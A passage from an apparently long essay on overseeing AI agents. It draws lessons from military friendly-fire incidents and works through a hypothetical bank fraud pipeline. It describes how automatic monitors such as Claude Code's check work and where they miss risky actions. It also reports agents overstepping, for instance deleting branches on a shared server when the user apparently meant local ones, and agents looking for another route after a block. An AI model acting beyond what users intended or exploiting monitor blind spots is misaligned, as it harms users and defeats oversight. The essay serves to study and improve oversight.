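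When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. The officers on the Vincennes similarly carried on after hearing "possible COMAIR". It may therefore be safer for the surrounding software to enforce the stop. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes a pause that blocks the agent's next action when a specific requirement is missing, then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the case to someone else.

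### Evidence that travels with the label

The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol but not the weak evidence behind it. The obvious remedy is to send each label with its evidence and some measure of confidence.

Results on passing confidence between agents are encouraging but limited. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, passing on a signal of the first agent's uncertainty made the next agent less overconfident with every model tested. The paper argues, though, that a single score is a poor signal because it doesn't explain the doubt or suggest what to do about it. *LProp* instead passed on information from inside the first model, and found that this helped later agents recover from errors more than the answers' probabilities did. A company that rents its models from a supplier usually can't see inside them, so it would have to rely on uncertainty expressed in words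 and numbers.

Written reasons appear to influence the next agent more than numbers do. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured how far one agent's view shifted the next agent's. Removing the written reason, leaving only a position and a confidence score, cut this influence by nearly four fifths. Removing the numbers and keeping the reason cut it by about a third. A label that reads "fraudulent, 60 per cent" may therefore do little to make the next agent hesitate, while a note that the customer had not replied at one in the morning might do more.

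However, a wrong reason can be just as persuasive as a right one, and the study's measure of influence doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The study therefore does not establish that written reasons lead to better decisions.

### A checker that works from raw data

In April 2003, battalion headquarters confirmed a false missile report using tracks from the same batteries that had sent it. A useful checker needs its own access to the evidence, and it may also need to assess that evidence without being influenced by the answer it is checking.

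Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave agents questions and the evidence needed to answer them. The agents answered 2,667 questions correctly when they worked alone, but got 297 of these (11 per cent) wrong after reading another agent's message. In 77 of 82 such cases that the researchers examined, the agent had copied the exact wrong answer from the message.

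Several simple remedies failed. Telling the agents to prioritise their own evidence did not help. Describing the message as an unverified tool output did not help either in the tests large enough to judge. Letting the agents answer before they saw the message also failed to protect them, although a similar precaution seems to help people.

Hiding the message raised accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points when the message was wrong, but lowered it by 21 to 25 points when the message was right. A pipeline could avoid this trade-off by keeping both answers. The checker would work from the raw records without seeing the label, and ordinary software would compare the two results and send any disagreement to a person. Gong and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would still miss errors that both agents made.

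The automatic check in Claude Code receives the user's requests and the commands the agent proposes to run, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic found that the check did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received these. Without them, it let through 17 per cent of 52 such cases and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

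That design keeps the agent's excuses from influencing the check, but it also removes the raw data. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the check cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. A fraud checker built this way would receive an instruction to close an account but no information about a house move.

### A pause before irreversible acts

The British board of inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile. AI agents also sometimes act too early. Liu and colleagues describe a task in which seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

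The closest test on AI agents used a check just before each irreversible act, not a delay. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and adjusted stock. They selected 62 runs in which the agent reliably failed through an honest mistake, such as overlooking a memo that changed the delivery dates. A second model watched each run and could replace one action just before it took effect. The researchers also restarted the agent from the same point with its original action, to separate the effect of the correction from luck.

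The five supervisor models raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They intervened needlessly in between 1 and 8 of 25 runs that were going well, but this did almost no harm. One of the two best supervisors was a small open-weight model, so a good supervisor doesn't have to be expensive.

All five stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but more than half of those runs still failed. Choosing the right correction was evidently harder than deciding to intervene. A supervisor in the fraud pipeline would have an easier job if it only had to hold the payments and call a person.

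None of this shows how much a delay would help. As in the Tornado case, the argument for a delay is that new evidence may turn up before anyone acts. That argument holds only if new evidence, such as a customer's reply, can arrive during the delay.

### Commands, silent components and stop controls

Three more measures rest mainly on analogy:

- **Commands with a single meaning.** "Bring your launchers to ready" meant preparation in one mode and a launch in the other. Similar misunderstandings happen with agents. Anthropic records a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning copies of a program's code, and may have wanted only the local ones gone. The agent set about deleting copies on the shared server. That is evidence of the problem, but not that a stricter vocabulary would solve it.
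- **A test that a silent component still works.** The Gettysburg's new watch did not know that its IFF was faulty. The nearest AI evidence comes from the failed tools in *AgentAbstain*, where models handled between 25 and 76 per cent of the pairs correctly. Those tasks measure how an agent reacts to a failure, not whether a routine test would have revealed it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* noticed visible failures far more readily than hidden ones, which at least suggests that making a failure visible is worthwhile.
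- **A stop control for whoever sees the error.** In the Red Sea, the people who recognised the jets mostly could not order the Gettysburg to stop. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' team experiments is related evidence, but that agent could rewrite the work as well as object to it. Claude Code has an automatic version of this control. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking a person.

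### One customer in two pipelines

Suppose the customer who is moving house makes the six payments at one in the morning, from the new phone, while the phone company's lookup service is down.

In the original pipeline, the labelling agent gets "no match" from the lookup and no reply to a text message, and the closing agent closes the account within minutes. Staff can veto closures, but nobody is watching at that hour. When the customer calls at eight, the support agent can only add a note to the file, and the rent payment bounces.

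Before the closure, the labelling agent could have caught the error by noticing that the money was going to a landlord and a removal firm, and a member of staff could have caught it and used the veto.

The reworked pipeline has six:

| Point | What changes | How it could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Phone lookup | The system regularly queries a phone that it knows is registered | The test fails, so the result becomes "unavailable" instead of "no match" |
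| Label | The labelling agent can answer "unknown" and must list missing evidence | "Unknown" leads to a hold on payments, never to a closure |
| Separate checker | Another agent reads the payment records without seeing the label | It recognises a house move, and the disagreement goes to a person |
| Overnight hold | The company holds outgoing payments but leaves the account open | The customer wakes up and answers the text |
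| Staff decision | A person sees both agents' answers, the records and what is missing | The reviewer notices the landlord, or that the lookup was down |
| Support call | The support agent can pause a closure for four hours | The customer calls, and the pause lasts until someone has looked |

The closing agent also accepts only two commands, "hold payments" and "close account", and neither can trigger the other. This would prevent a closure that nobody had ordered, but it would not correct a wrong label.

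Several of the six points rely on the same payment records, so they are not independent checks. If those records had the wrong time zone, both agents and the reviewer would see the same false pattern of night-time spending. Only the customer's reply or phone call would bring in evidence from outside the company's records. A thief with the customer's phone could also answer the text, so a large payment might justify a call to an older number for the customer.

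### What the checks cost

Suppose, as before, that the pipeline labels 60 accounts fraudulent each night and that 20 of them belong to honest customers. Suppose also that it gives the new "unknown" label to the accounts of another 40 honest customers, whom the old pipeline would have left alone. Staff then have 100 cases to review every morning.

Reviews in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study took roughly five to ten minutes each. At that pace, 100 cases a day would take 8 to 17 hours to review and need one to three people on duty, including weekends. The separate checker would cost far less. Xie and colleagues put the cost of automatically checking one request at $0.009, or 90 cents for 100, although a fraud case would involve more text.

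With some more invented prices, the nightly bill looks like this:

| Item | Cost per night |
|---|---|
| Staff, at £30 an hour | £250 to £500 |
| Inconvenience to 60 honest customers, at £10 each | £600 |
| Theft by the 2 per cent of 40 thieves who get past the hold, at £1,000 each | £800 |
| Total | £1,650 to £1,900 |

If a wrongful closure does £200 of harm, the old pipeline's 20 mistakes a night cost £4,000. The new checks pay for themselves if they prevent at least nine or ten of those closures. If 70 per cent of the affected customers confirm their payments by morning, the hold alone would prevent 14. But if 400 honest customers were classed as "unknown" instead of 40, the extra inconvenience and staff time would make the checks cost more than they saved.

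Extra checks can also make people overconfident. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* may have been confident partly because the code had passed a test, even though they knew the test was incomplete. A reviewer who knows that two agents have already examined a case might look less carefully. The company could test for this by planting a few false cases each week and recording how many the staff catch, a figure the Army never had for its Patriot crews.

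Checks do less harm when they apply only to the steps that need them. Claude Code's automatic check skips actions that only read files. It also skips edits within the user's project, which the user can undo. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job, so most false alarms lead only to a retry.

### When an automatic reviewer beats a tired person

Human review may not be worthwhile if people catch only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the automatic check's, they would have refused about 16. Adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have meant interrupting people all day.

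Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

For long series of routine requests, the evidence favours automated checks over human approval, but people may still help in other cases. The testers saw one command at a time and had no special knowledge, whereas a fraud reviewer can telephone the customer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and described its automated check as arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

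Some work moves too fast for people to check. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. In *ReplayRCA*, simulated shop workers reached an irreversible act an average of 17 times per run. At five minutes per check, a person would spend almost an hour and a half supervising one run.

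*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people have to supervise an agent while it is working. Reviewing only the finished work would be faster, but the paper argues that this can't reliably catch the agent's errors, some of which are damaging or irreversible by then.

Both points can be right if people and machines do different jobs. A person can approve the plan, limit what the agent may do and handle the cases that automatic checks escalate. The automatic checks can examine each irreversible action as it comes up. A burst of difficult cases could still overwhelm the few people on duty, as a missile raid can overwhelm a Patriot crew, but a payments company can at least put the excess cases on hold.

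### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

The requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. A separate duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies.

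Hawley criticised the standard of merely having a person at the console, and Article 14 requires more than that. Its requirement that people be able to override and stop the system fits the lesson of the Gettysburg. The requirement that they be aware of automation bias is probably the weakest, since explaining the problem to Skitka's students reduced only one of their two kinds of error.

The article does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and for most systems it does not require them to have a separate source of evidence. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. But two people comparing the same blurred photograph can easily make the same mistake.

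The law would probably not apply to the fraud pipeline. The high-risk uses include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, but the Act's entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The customer who is moving house would then depend on the company choosing to add the checks itself.
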